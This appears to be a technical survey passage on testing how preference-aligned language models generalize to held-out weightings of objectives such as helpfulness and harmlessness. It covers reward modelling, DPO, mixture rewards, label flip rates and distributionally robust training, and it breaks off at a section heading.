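# Held-out mixtures of objectives as a test of alignment generalization

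## Aligning a model to several objectives at once

Alignment training adjusts a language model so that its responses fit what people want. People usually want several qualities in the same response, and on some prompts those qualities conflict. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give a mild example: a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, their model lists deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear, and recommends hunting as a way to spend time outdoors. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replies "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." With equal weights, it gives roughly the same list as the helpful response, then tells the user to check local laws and get a licence.

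Two people can agree on which answer is most helpful and which is most harmless, but disagree on which is best because they weight the two qualities differently. In one family of tests based on this, the tester scores responses on several attributes (qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty), trains a model on preferences that reflect one set of weights, and then measures it under another set.

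Such a test only has something to measure if the attributes conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate data for each at the AI company Anthropic. Some crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. A scoring model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. If it had simply learned nothing relevant to the other dataset, it would have scored at chance, so the features that count in a response's favor on one dataset must often count against it on the other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, still describe helpfulness and harmlessness as often anti-correlated.

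Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to combine than most objectives, though. Bai and colleagues added summarization quality as a further objective and found no loss in either summarization or the original objectives. On a summarization task, Lee and colleagues used two scoring models, one for stating the main point and one for adding nothing false. The two scores were almost independent, so there was little to trade off. The conflict also depends on the prompt. A helpful answer to a question about the capital of France, for example, is also harmless. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) traces the conflict to prompts that limit which combinations of scores any response can reach.

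### From choices to a trained model

Alignment usually starts from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which a rater preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests apologizing, giving a reason and proposing a new date. The rejected one suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

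To get from choices to numbers, researchers assume that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that a higher score makes a response more likely to win. The standard assumption about how much more likely is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

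Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be picked. A response that leads by one point is picked 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points about 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a rater who perceives each score with some random noise added and picks the response whose score looks larger. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score on a prompt has no effect. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the rater pick the higher-scoring response almost every time.

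A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce such scores. Its training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over a dataset of pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. In words, it adjusts the scores until the choices in the data look as probable as possible. A reward model can cover a single attribute or overall quality, depending on what the raters were judging.

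The next step trains the language model itself against these scores. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the same model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses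 like those it was trained on, and a policy without a penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The first worry has experimental support. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one reward model while scoring its responses with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the scores from the reward model used for training were higher. But the team set its own penalty very low and suspected that it could have done without one, so the penalty is standard practice but not proven to be necessary.

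The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and wrote the reward in terms of the policy, which leaves an awkward extra term that depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores on the same prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that works on preference pairs directly, known as direct preference optimization (DPO):

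$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. When a program labels the pairs, however, the labels still come from a reward model, and DPO inherits that model's errors.

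Preference training is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it after instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of answering requests, and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training covers style and the human preferences that are hard to quantify, and people differ on these.

### Weightings and the mixture reward

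Suppose there are $K$ attributes, each with its own score $r_1, \dots, r_K$. A weighting $w = (w_1, \dots, w_K)$ is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one and say how much each attribute counts. The mixture reward is the single score that results from combining the attribute scores, nearly always by a weighted sum:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

The set of all weightings is a line segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ for two attributes and a triangle for three. For any number of attributes, it is called a simplex. At its corners, one attribute gets all the weight, as in the settings that produced the bare list of animals and the flat refusal.

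Changing the weights on two objectives can reverse which response is preferred. In an invented example, response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, while response B scores 0.3 and 0.8. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1 - w$, A's mixture reward is $0.4 + 0.5w$ and B's is $0.8 - 0.5w$, so A has the higher reward when $w$ is above 0.4. A rater who uses $w = 0.9$ prefers A and one who uses $w = 0.1$ prefers B, even though both use the same attribute scores. If B had scored 0.3 and 0.2 instead, A would be better on both attributes and preferred under every weighting. How much a new weighting changes the preferences therefore depends on the response pairs as well as on the distance between the weightings.

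The weights in this definition apply to raw scores, so if one reward model's scores are spread ten times as widely as another's, it largely determines the combined reward even when the weights are equal. Weights can also be applied to losses. Chen and colleagues give every attribute its own preferred and rejected response and its own DPO loss, then weight the losses when combining them. A mixture reward instead fixes the preferred response in each pair before training starts, so the policy gets no information about conflicts between attributes.

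### The test in its simplest form

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, ran one of the simplest versions of this test. They scored text from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an emotion classifier. They then trained on preference pairs made from a mixture of two of those scores, with weight 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear, and measured the trained models at other mixtures with progressively more weight on anger. Mixtures used only for testing are held-out weightings. The experiment's purpose was to compare ordinary DPO with variants built to withstand such shifts. Ordinary DPO did best near its training mixture and degraded badly as the weight on anger grew.

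Xu and colleagues observe that preferences vary with region, demographic group, language and time, while the training data stay fixed, so a model may fail for users who want something other than what the original raters wanted. In such a preference shift, a different response to the same prompt becomes the better one. Collecting new judgments from another population is slow and expensive, whereas changing the weight on an objective takes almost no time or money and lets the tester control exactly how large the change is. The hope is that a model that performs well across weightings will also stay aligned when users' preferences change, so the test may be useful even with objectives few people need, such as writing angrier text.

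The argument works only if people differ from one another in roughly the way that weightings of the objectives differ. The emotion experiment relied on this large assumption and could not have tested it.

### Three tasks that share the form

Researchers have studied at least three problems in which a system is trained on some weightings of the objectives and tested on others. The problems differ in what information the system has about the new weighting.

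Xu and colleagues' models are fixed policies. Each is trained at one weighting and receives only the prompt, so it gives the same responses whichever weighting the tester uses. This tightly limits what the test can reveal. If the tester reports the average mixture reward and the mixture is a weighted sum, the result at any weighting is the same weighted sum of the policy's average attribute scores. Anyone who has measured the policy at the corners can therefore calculate every other result. Because a fixed policy can't adapt, it does well at a held-out weighting when its responses were already decent on the attributes that gained weight.

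A conditioned policy takes the new weighting $w$ as an input, so its responses follow $\pi(y \mid x, w)$. Lee and colleagues write the weights at the front of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train one model across many weightings. In the hunting example, only the weights changed between the list and the refusal. The tester gradually shifts all the weight from one objective to another and checks whether the responses change as they should. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Orchestrator* that users often struggle to say how honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should balance when they ask for advice on a sensitive political topic.

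A preference predictor has to infer the weighting from a few choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of base scoring functions learned from many users' choices. These functions stay fixed for a new user, so the Bradley–Terry formula reduces finding the weights to logistic regression on that user's answers. The method always asks next about the pair whose answer is most uncertain, and it needs 10 to 20 questions. The base functions need not match any named attribute, and the weights need not sum to one. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah et al., 2024) sets a similar problem with simulated users, whose choices come from a weighted sum of ten public reward models. Each new user has only a short history. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the simulated users faithfully represent human behaviour.

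Earlier research on multi-objective decision-making drew similar distinctions. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) separates problems with known weights, where one policy is enough, from problems where the weights are unknown during training, and notes that weights may also change over time. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) treats changing weights as a separate scenario. In those terms, the fixed-policy test uses a solution for known weights after the weights have changed.

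A good result on one task is weak evidence about the others, because each leaves out an ability that another one needs. For the hunting prompt, a fixed policy that always gives the middle answer, the list with a reminder about licences, could score respectably across much of the range, but it can't refuse for one user and answer freely for the next. A conditioned policy can do both, but it needs weights as input, and a user who has only chosen between ten pairs of responses hasn't stated any. A predictor may correctly predict from those ten choices that this user prefers refusals, but it only ranks responses that already exist, so Shenfeld and colleagues need a further method to steer the language model once they have estimated the user's preferences.

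Combining the abilities introduces a failure that testing each one separately would miss. If the predictor gets a user's weights wrong, the conditioned policy will give that user the wrong answer even if it follows its instructions perfectly.

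## How a held-out weighting is made, and how large a shift it is

All three tasks need responses scored on each attribute, a rule for combining the scores, labels made under one weighting, and a measurement made under another. Some of the tester's choices in setting these up determine how hard the test is before anyone trains a model. For example, moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.8 to 0.2 can reverse most of the labels or none of them, depending on the attributes, the responses, and the units of the scores.

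### Scoring the responses

The tester needs at least two responses to each prompt and a score for every response on every attribute. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three human annotators rate both responses to each of 10,681 prompts, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used the language model GPT-4 as the rater, which allowed a much larger dataset. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each instruction, and GPT-4 scored the resulting 255,864 responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

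These datasets include scores only for their own responses. To score new responses, including those of the model under test, a tester needs a scoring program. Xu and colleagues added a classification layer to GPT-2 and used its five outputs, one per emotion and each between 0 and 1, as attribute scores. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) built a similar classifier on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer small model. To train it to recognize several emotions in one text, they joined up to three randomly chosen texts and merged their labels.

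### Combining the scores

The usual rule is the weighted sum, which Xu and colleagues call convex mixing. They also tried a weighted geometric mean:

$$r_w^{\text{geo}}(x,y) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y)^{\,w_k}$$

A weighted product needs positive scores. A score near zero on any attribute with substantial weight brings the product close to zero, whereas in a weighted sum a high score on another attribute can make up for it.

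An invented example with three responses to one prompt shows how much the rule matters. Each of the last four columns gives the weighted sum for the helpfulness weight shown, with the remaining weight on harmlessness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
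| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

At weight 0.8 the order is A, B, C, and at 0.2 it is C, B, A. As functions of the helpfulness weight $w$, the mixture rewards are $0.2 + 0.7w$ for A, $0.7 - 0.1w$ for B and $0.9 - 0.7w$ for C. A and B are equal at $w = 0.625$, A and C at 0.5, and B and C at about 0.333. A move from 0.8 to 0.2 passes all three points and reverses every pair. A move from 0.8 to 0.7 passes none of them, so for this prompt, a model trained at 0.8 and tested at 0.7 is tested on the same ranking it was trained on.

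With the geometric mean, the crossing points are about 0.755, 0.5 and 0.186. The small move from 0.8 to 0.7 now reverses a pair, because A's low harmlessness lowers its score more and B overtakes it sooner. The large move to 0.2 reverses only two pairs, since B is still ahead of C. With the geometric mean, the tester also can't calculate a fixed policy's results at other weightings from its average attribute scores, because the average of a product doesn't follow from the averages of its factors. The tester has to measure each weighting separately.

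### A weight depends on the units

Suppose the harmlessness scorer in the example had used a scale from 0 to 10, so that A, B and C scored 2, 7 and 9. The responses are the same, but with weight 0.8 on helpfulness, the weighted sums are now 1.12, 1.88 and 1.96, which reverses the order to C, B, A. Moving the weight to 0.2 leaves that order unchanged, whereas with the original scores the same change in weight reversed every label.

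In general, multiplying attribute $k$'s scores by $s_k$ and then applying a weighting $w$ gives the same ranking as applying this weighting to the original scores:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k s_k}{\sum_j w_j s_j}$$

In the example, the nominal weight of 0.8 on helpfulness amounts to $0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 \times 10)$, or about 0.29.

Even when all attributes are rated on the same scale, those whose scores vary more have more influence under equal weights. All the ratings in HelpSteer2 run from 0 to 4, but Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.27 for helpfulness and only 0.65 for coherence, because nearly every response was coherent (the average coherence rating was 3.64). Equal weights on these two raw ratings would give helpfulness about two thirds of the influence. A tester can correct this by dividing each attribute's scores by their standard deviation before applying the weights,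 but then has to report which responses were used to calculate the standard deviations.

A geometric mean avoids part of the problem, because multiplying all harmlessness scores by ten multiplies every response's mixture reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding a constant to the scores can still change the ranking.

### From combined scores to labels

In the emotion test, Xu and colleagues generated two responses per prompt and drew the label at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, using the mixture reward as the hidden score. How often the worse response wins again depends on the units. If scores between 0 and 1 are used in the formula unscaled, two responses can differ by at most one point, and even a response with a full one-point lead wins only 73% of the time. At weight 0.8 in the worked example, A would beat B in 53% of draws and C in 60%. Two draws for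 A and B at the same weighting would disagree about half the time, so sampled labels can't be used to count how many preferences a new weighting has changed. Counting those changes requires a label that always favors the response with the higher mixture reward.

Jian and Yang sampled eight responses to each prompt, kept the best and the worst under the training weighting, and discarded the pair if the two mixture rewards differed by less than 0.02. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues likewise kept the best and worst of ten responses. Choosing pairs this way makes the labels clear and removes most of the close pairs, whose labels a small change in weights would reverse most easily.

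Selecting pairs this way also makes the choice of pairs depend on the weighting. At weight 0.8, the pair in the example is A over C. At 0.6, B scores 0.64, A 0.62 and C 0.48, so the pair becomes B over C. A still beats C, but the dataset no longer includes that comparison.

Whole-number ratings create ties. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4 often gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair identical scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, labelled tied pairs at random, while *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) describes dropping every HelpSteer pair that tied on either of the paper's two attributes. Ties are especially troublesome at the corners. If two responses tie on truthfulness, a rater who cares only about truthfulness has no preference between them, but a rater who gives a weight of 0.01 to something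 else usually has one.

### Choosing the weightings and the measure

Xu and colleagues tested a series of weightings, while Jian and Yang tested a single distant one, raising the weight on anger from 0.2 to 0.8. The standard for doing well at that weighting depends on the measure.

One option is to have the model write new responses and average their mixture reward at the test weighting. This comes closest to what a user would experience, but the average can fall for reasons unrelated to the model. In the worked example, a system that always gave the best of the three responses would score 0.76 at weight 0.8, 0.65 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.2. The score is lowest at 0.5 because the prompt has no response that is excellent on both attributes. A falling curve is therefore evidence of a failure only when compared with the curve of a model trained at each test weighting.

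Jian and Yang instead measured preference accuracy, which does not require the model to write anything. For each test pair, the tester checks whether training raised the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the other response. The DPO loss uses the same comparison. Preference accuracy treats a pair with a small difference the same as a pair with a large one, and a model that ranks other systems' responses well may still write poor ones.

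A tester can also report the average score on each attribute separately, to show which attributes improved and which got worse. Xu and colleagues did this for models trained on scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model with 19 attribute scores.

### The label flip rate

The label flip rate is the share of response pairs whose preferred response changes when the weighting changes. It is a better guide to the size of the shift than the distance between the two weightings. A tester who has the attribute scores can count the flips. With a few assumptions, a tester can also calculate the rate in advance.

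Suppose two responses to the same prompt have scores that differ by $d_k$ on attribute $k$. Under weighting $w$, the label depends only on the sign of $D = \sum_k w_k d_k$. Under a new weighting $w'$, it depends only on the sign of $D' = \sum_k w'_k d_k$, so the label flips when the two signs differ.

Now assume that the differences follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The zero mean costs nothing, because which response comes first in a pair is arbitrary. $D$ and $D'$ are then jointly normal too, and their correlation is

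$$c = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w'}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\;\sqrt{w'^\top \Sigma\, w'}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences. Dividing $D$ and $D'$ by their standard deviations leaves the signs alone and lets us write $D' = cD + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,E$, where $E$ is a standard normal variable independent of $D$.

Plot every pair as a point with coordinates $(D, E)$. The cloud of points is circular, so every direction from the center is equally likely. The points with $D > 0$ fill one half of the plane. The points with $D' > 0$ fill another half, whose boundary is turned by an angle $\theta$ with $\cos\theta = c$. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges, each $\theta$ wide, which together take up $2\theta$ of the full circle of $2\pi$. So

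$$\text{label flip rate} = \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

No labels flip if the two mixture rewards correlate perfectly ($c = 1$), half flip if they are uncorrelated ($c = 0$), and all flip if they are exact opposites ($c = -1$). Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive the special case of a move from one corner to another, where all the weight shifts from one attribute to another. In that case $c$ is the correlation $\rho$ between the two attributes, and they give the probability that the attributes disagree as $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which equals $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$.

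For two attributes with equal variance, a move from weights of (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives

$$c = \frac{0.18 + 0.82\rho}{0.82 + 0.18\rho}$$

This large change in the weights flips only about 12% of the labels if the attributes correlate at 0.9, but 43% if they are uncorrelated and 60% if they correlate at −0.5.

The flip rate also limits how accurate a fixed policy can be. A model that learned its training preferences perfectly would agree with the new labels on every pair that didn't flip and on none that did, so its accuracy would be 88%, 57% and 40% in these three cases. The last figure is worse than guessing because the new labels weight the objectives differently, not because the model failed to learn.

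Without the flip rate, a reader can't tell whether a small drop in accuracy means that the model is robust or that the shift was mild. When Jian and Yang moved the weight on anger, the accuracy of ordinary DPO on their smallest model fell only from 86.9% to 82.9%. If the test had used the same pairs with new labels, and the model had been equally accurate on all of them, that drop would mean only about 5% of the labels flipped. Testing on freshly chosen best and worst responses could also make the shift milder.

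Keeping only widely separated pairs can lower or raise the flip rate, depending on how the attributes are correlated. Suppose two responses differ by two standard deviations under the training weighting (0.9, 0.1). If the attributes are uncorrelated, the chance of a flip at (0.1, 0.9) drops from 43% to 33%. If their correlation is −0.5, it rises from 60% to 75%, because a clear win under the training weighting then makes a loss under the held-out weighting more likely.

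### Flip rates in real datasets

The next table applies the formula to published correlations. The correlations between helpfulness and the other HelpSteer2 attributes come from Wang and colleagues, and the UltraFeedback correlation comes from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. The flip rates apply when the tester has first rescaled both attributes to the same standard deviation.

| Attributes | Correlation | Flips, (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) | Flips, corner to corner |
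|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness (HelpSteer2) | 0.94 | 9% | 11% |
| Truthfulness and instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.63 | 23% | 28% |
| Helpfulness and coherence (HelpSteer2) | 0.50 | 28% | 33% |
| Helpfulness and complexity (HelpSteer2) | 0.18 | 37% | 44% |
| Helpfulness and verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 0.06 | 41% | 48% |

These figures are rough. The HelpSteer2 correlations are across all responses, but the formula needs the correlation between score differences within a pair. If some prompts are hard, both responses to them will tend to score low on both attributes, which raises the overall correlation without affecting the differences. The true flip rate is then higher than the table suggests. Rating noise has the opposite effect, because it weakens the correlation and adds flips that reflect no real conflict. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed well on helpfulness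 (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on coherence and complexity (both 0.43). Ties also make the scores depart from a smooth normal distribution.

Even so, the rows differ too much to ignore. Shifting weight between helpfulness and correctness barely tests generalization. One of Xu and colleagues' ArmoRM training mixtures weighted these two attributes equally. If ArmoRM's scores correlate as the human ratings do, testing the model trained on that mixture on helpfulness alone changes about 5% of the labels.

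The correlations also depend on which responses are rated. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that helpfulness correlated at 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence in the original dataset. In the next dataset, the correlation with correctness rose to 0.94 and the correlation with coherence fell to 0.50. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the stronger models that wrote the newer responses. Almost all of these responses were coherent, so factual accuracy did more to determine which were helpful. Moving all the weight from helpfulness to correctness would flip about 18% of labels on the older responses and 11% on the newer ones.

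Lee and colleagues scored responses from a model not yet optimized for helpfulness or harmlessness, and found that the reward models for these two attributes put a pair of responses in the same order only 26% of the time. The figure was the same for prompts from HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, and for prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails. Moving all the weight from one objective to the other therefore flips 74% of the labels. For humor and helpfulness, the flip rates on the same two sets of prompts are 62% and 64%.

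Lee and colleagues also report rank correlations for the same scores, which can be used to check the formula. With these converted to ordinary correlations in the standard way, the formula gives 73% and 74% for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 62% and 65% for humor and helpfulness, all within about one point of the measured rates. The normal approximation therefore seems good enough for the continuous scores of reward models, whatever its problems with whole-number ratings.

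Given these correlations, moving the weights from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) flips about 27% of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness as Lee and colleagues measured them, but about 6% for UltraFeedback's truthfulness and instruction-following. Readers therefore can't judge how large a shift is if a paper reports only the change in weights.

Some testers filter the pairs to raise the flip rate. *CoPL* (2025) describes a benchmark made from UltraFeedback in which each simulated user judges by a single attribute. The version with two kinds of user leaves out every pair on which the two kinds agree, so its flip rate between the two corners is 100%. The version with four attributes drops only the pairs on which all users agree. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports results separately for conflicting and non-conflicting pairs. Most pairs in its data don't conflict, and models trained on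 those score much like models trained on all the pairs. The scores change on the conflicting pairs.

Pairs without a conflict are a problem in training as well as in testing, because they carry the same label under every weighting and so contain no information about which weighting produced them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this by labelling UltraFeedback pairs with weight 0.25 on truthfulness and 0.75 on instruction-following. They built training sets in which the correlation between the two score differences ranged from 0 to 0.9, then tested reward models on pairs where the attributes disagree. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated attributes and 57.8% after training at a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so testing on those pairs alone would have given little sign of the problem. The weighting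 was the same in training and testing, so a model can fail at a held-out weighting partly because its training data contained too little evidence for it to learn the original weighting.

### Mixing data instead of scores

Bai and colleagues ran an early, similar test in 2022. They trained reward models on datasets that ranged from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%. They kept every dataset at 42,000 comparisons, the number of harmlessness comparisons they had. The models trained at the two ends of the range had the worse-than-chance accuracy mentioned earlier, which a flip rate well above one half would produce.

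Larger models were less affected by the data mixture. Their accuracy, averaged over both objectives, rose steeply once the data contained a little of each and then stayed fairly flat. Bai and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the training loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion.

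In these mixtures, each comparison reflects only one objective and comes with the kind of prompt used for that objective, because Bai and colleagues collected the two kinds of comparison separately. A reward model can therefore satisfy both objectives by identifying the kind of prompt and applying the matching standard, and Bai and colleagues suspect that theirs did roughly this. That doesn't work under a mixture reward, because both attributes count in every pair, and the weighting determines which response is preferred when they conflict.

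Because each objective has its own prompts, switching objectives also changes the kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar separated the two effects using a version of the same data with artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as harmlessness judgments on ordinary requests. Their reward models received the objective as an input. When each objective appeared in training only with its own kind of prompt, accuracy was 64–68% on familiar combinations and 54–55% on swapped ones. When the training data paired objectives and prompts at random, accuracy on the swapped combinations rose to 60–64%. Unfamiliar combinations can therefore bring accuracy close to chance even when the model is given the objective, though it stayed well above the accuracy that Bai and colleagues saw.

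### From a nearby weighting to new people

Researchers use "held-out" for conditions that lie at very different distances from training.

The mildest shift is to a weighting between two that the model has trained on. Because $D$ is a weighted sum, a response that beats another at two weightings also beats it at every weighting in between, so every comparison comes out as it did at one of the two trained weightings. But the best response overall can be one that was not best at either. In the worked example, A is best at weight 0.8 and C at 0.2, but B is best at 0.5. A model trained only to produce the top response at 0.8 and 0.2 would never have learned to give B.

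A corner, where one objective gets all the weight, is harder if training covered only the middle of the range. B beats both other responses at weights 0.4 and 0.6, but A beats B at a weight of 1 on helpfulness, and the training labels gave no evidence of this.

Testing on an attribute that had no weight in training is a larger shift. The size of the shift depends on the attribute's correlation with the training mixture, and the attribute's name can be misleading. For a model trained only on helpfulness in HelpSteer2, correctness and verbosity are both unseen attributes, but the formula gives a flip rate of 11% for correctness and 48% for verbosity. Good results on correctness are therefore nearly guaranteed, while the training labels are almost no guide to verbosity.

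The tester can also keep the attribute and replace the reward model that scores it. This changes both the scoring errors and how the attribute is defined in practice, and the new scores may not match any weighting of the original ones. Using a different dataset also changes the prompts. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, repeated the emotion and ArmoRM tests and added one on HH-RLHF without training on that data.

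The furthest condition is a set of real people whose judgments were not used in training. Jian and Yang factor a preference dataset into three distributions: prompts, responses given the prompt, and labels given both. A new weighting applied to the same pairs changes only the labels, whereas new people may also change the prompts, and their preferences may vary with what they ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a population of medical experts and untrained users. The experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and tend to prefer such answers. A tester who only reweights attributes on the untrained users' prompts would never see the experts' questions.

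## Models trained at one weighting and tested at others

A fixed policy can't adapt to a new weighting, so any protection has to come from training, before anyone knows what the new weighting will be. Xu and colleagues, Sahu and Wells, and Jian and Yang each propose training methods meant to provide that protection. All three teams build on distributionally robust optimization, an approach from statistics, and tested their methods on mixtures of anger and fear.

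### Training on the worst nearby data

DPO minimizes the average loss over the training pairs. Distributionally robust training considers every data distribution within some distance of the training distribution, finds the one on which the model does worst, and minimizes the loss there:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P:\, D(P, P_0) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $z$ for a labelled preference pair, $\ell$ for its loss and $P_0$ for the training distribution. $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and the radius $\rho$ limits how far the worst-case distribution can be from $P_0$. At a radius of zero, this is ordinary training. A larger radius covers larger changes, but it also prepares the model for many that will never happen.

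The formula doesn't include attributes, and the training program isn't given any indication that anger might gain weight. The method is guaranteed to help only if the data under the new weighting fall within the radius.

Xu and colleagues built two versions, which differ in how they measure distance. KL DPO uses the KL divergence. Under this measure, a distribution that contains a pair missing from the training data is infinitely far away, so the worst case can only make existing pairs more or less common. It gives each pair a weight that grows exponentially with its loss:

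$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ concentrates training more on the hardest pairs. If two pairs have losses of 0.6 and 0.8, the second counts 1.2 times as much as the first at $\tau = 1$, but 7.4 times as much at $\tau = 0.1$.

Wasserstein DPO measures distance by how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so the worst case can include pairs that differ slightly from the training pairs. For a small radius, this is nearly the same as adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

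$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\rVert^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla_z \ell$ measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input. Text is discrete, so the program takes the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that the model uses to represent words or pieces of words. Xu and colleagues also drop the square root, because each processor handles only a few pairs at a time, which makes the average inside the root noisy. The penalty requires a second gradient computation at every step, and they tested only KL DPO on their largest model because they lacked computing power.

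A new weighting changes only the labels in the data, and neither version matches that. Both keep the labels as they are: KL DPO gives some pairs more weight, and Wasserstein DPO in practice shifts the embeddings slightly. The theorem behind the Wasserstein penalty also assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows, as sampling error does. But a move from 0.1 to 0.9 stays the same size however many pairs the tester collects. In theory, then, the penalty seems better suited to protecting against sampling error than against a change of weights.

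KL DPO could still help indirectly. In the emotion test, Xu and colleagues drew the labels at random, so many pairs are labeled in favor of the response with the lower mixture reward. Once the policy has learned the general pattern, those pairs have the highest losses, and KL DPO gives them extra weight. This probably weakens the policy's preference for fear, so it loses less reward when the test mixture gives fear no weight. Stopping training earlier would also weaken that preference.

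Xu and colleagues also prove that the parameters found by their methods approach the ideal robust parameters as the data grow, but the convergence is slow. Halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells point out that the proof is missing a step, because it applies a bound for one fixed policy to a policy that depends on the data. They supply the step for their own method and reach the faster rate with two of its three variants. These theorems concern how quickly training finds the best robust policy, not how well that policy does at a particular held-out weighting.

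### Letting groups, prompts and labels change separately

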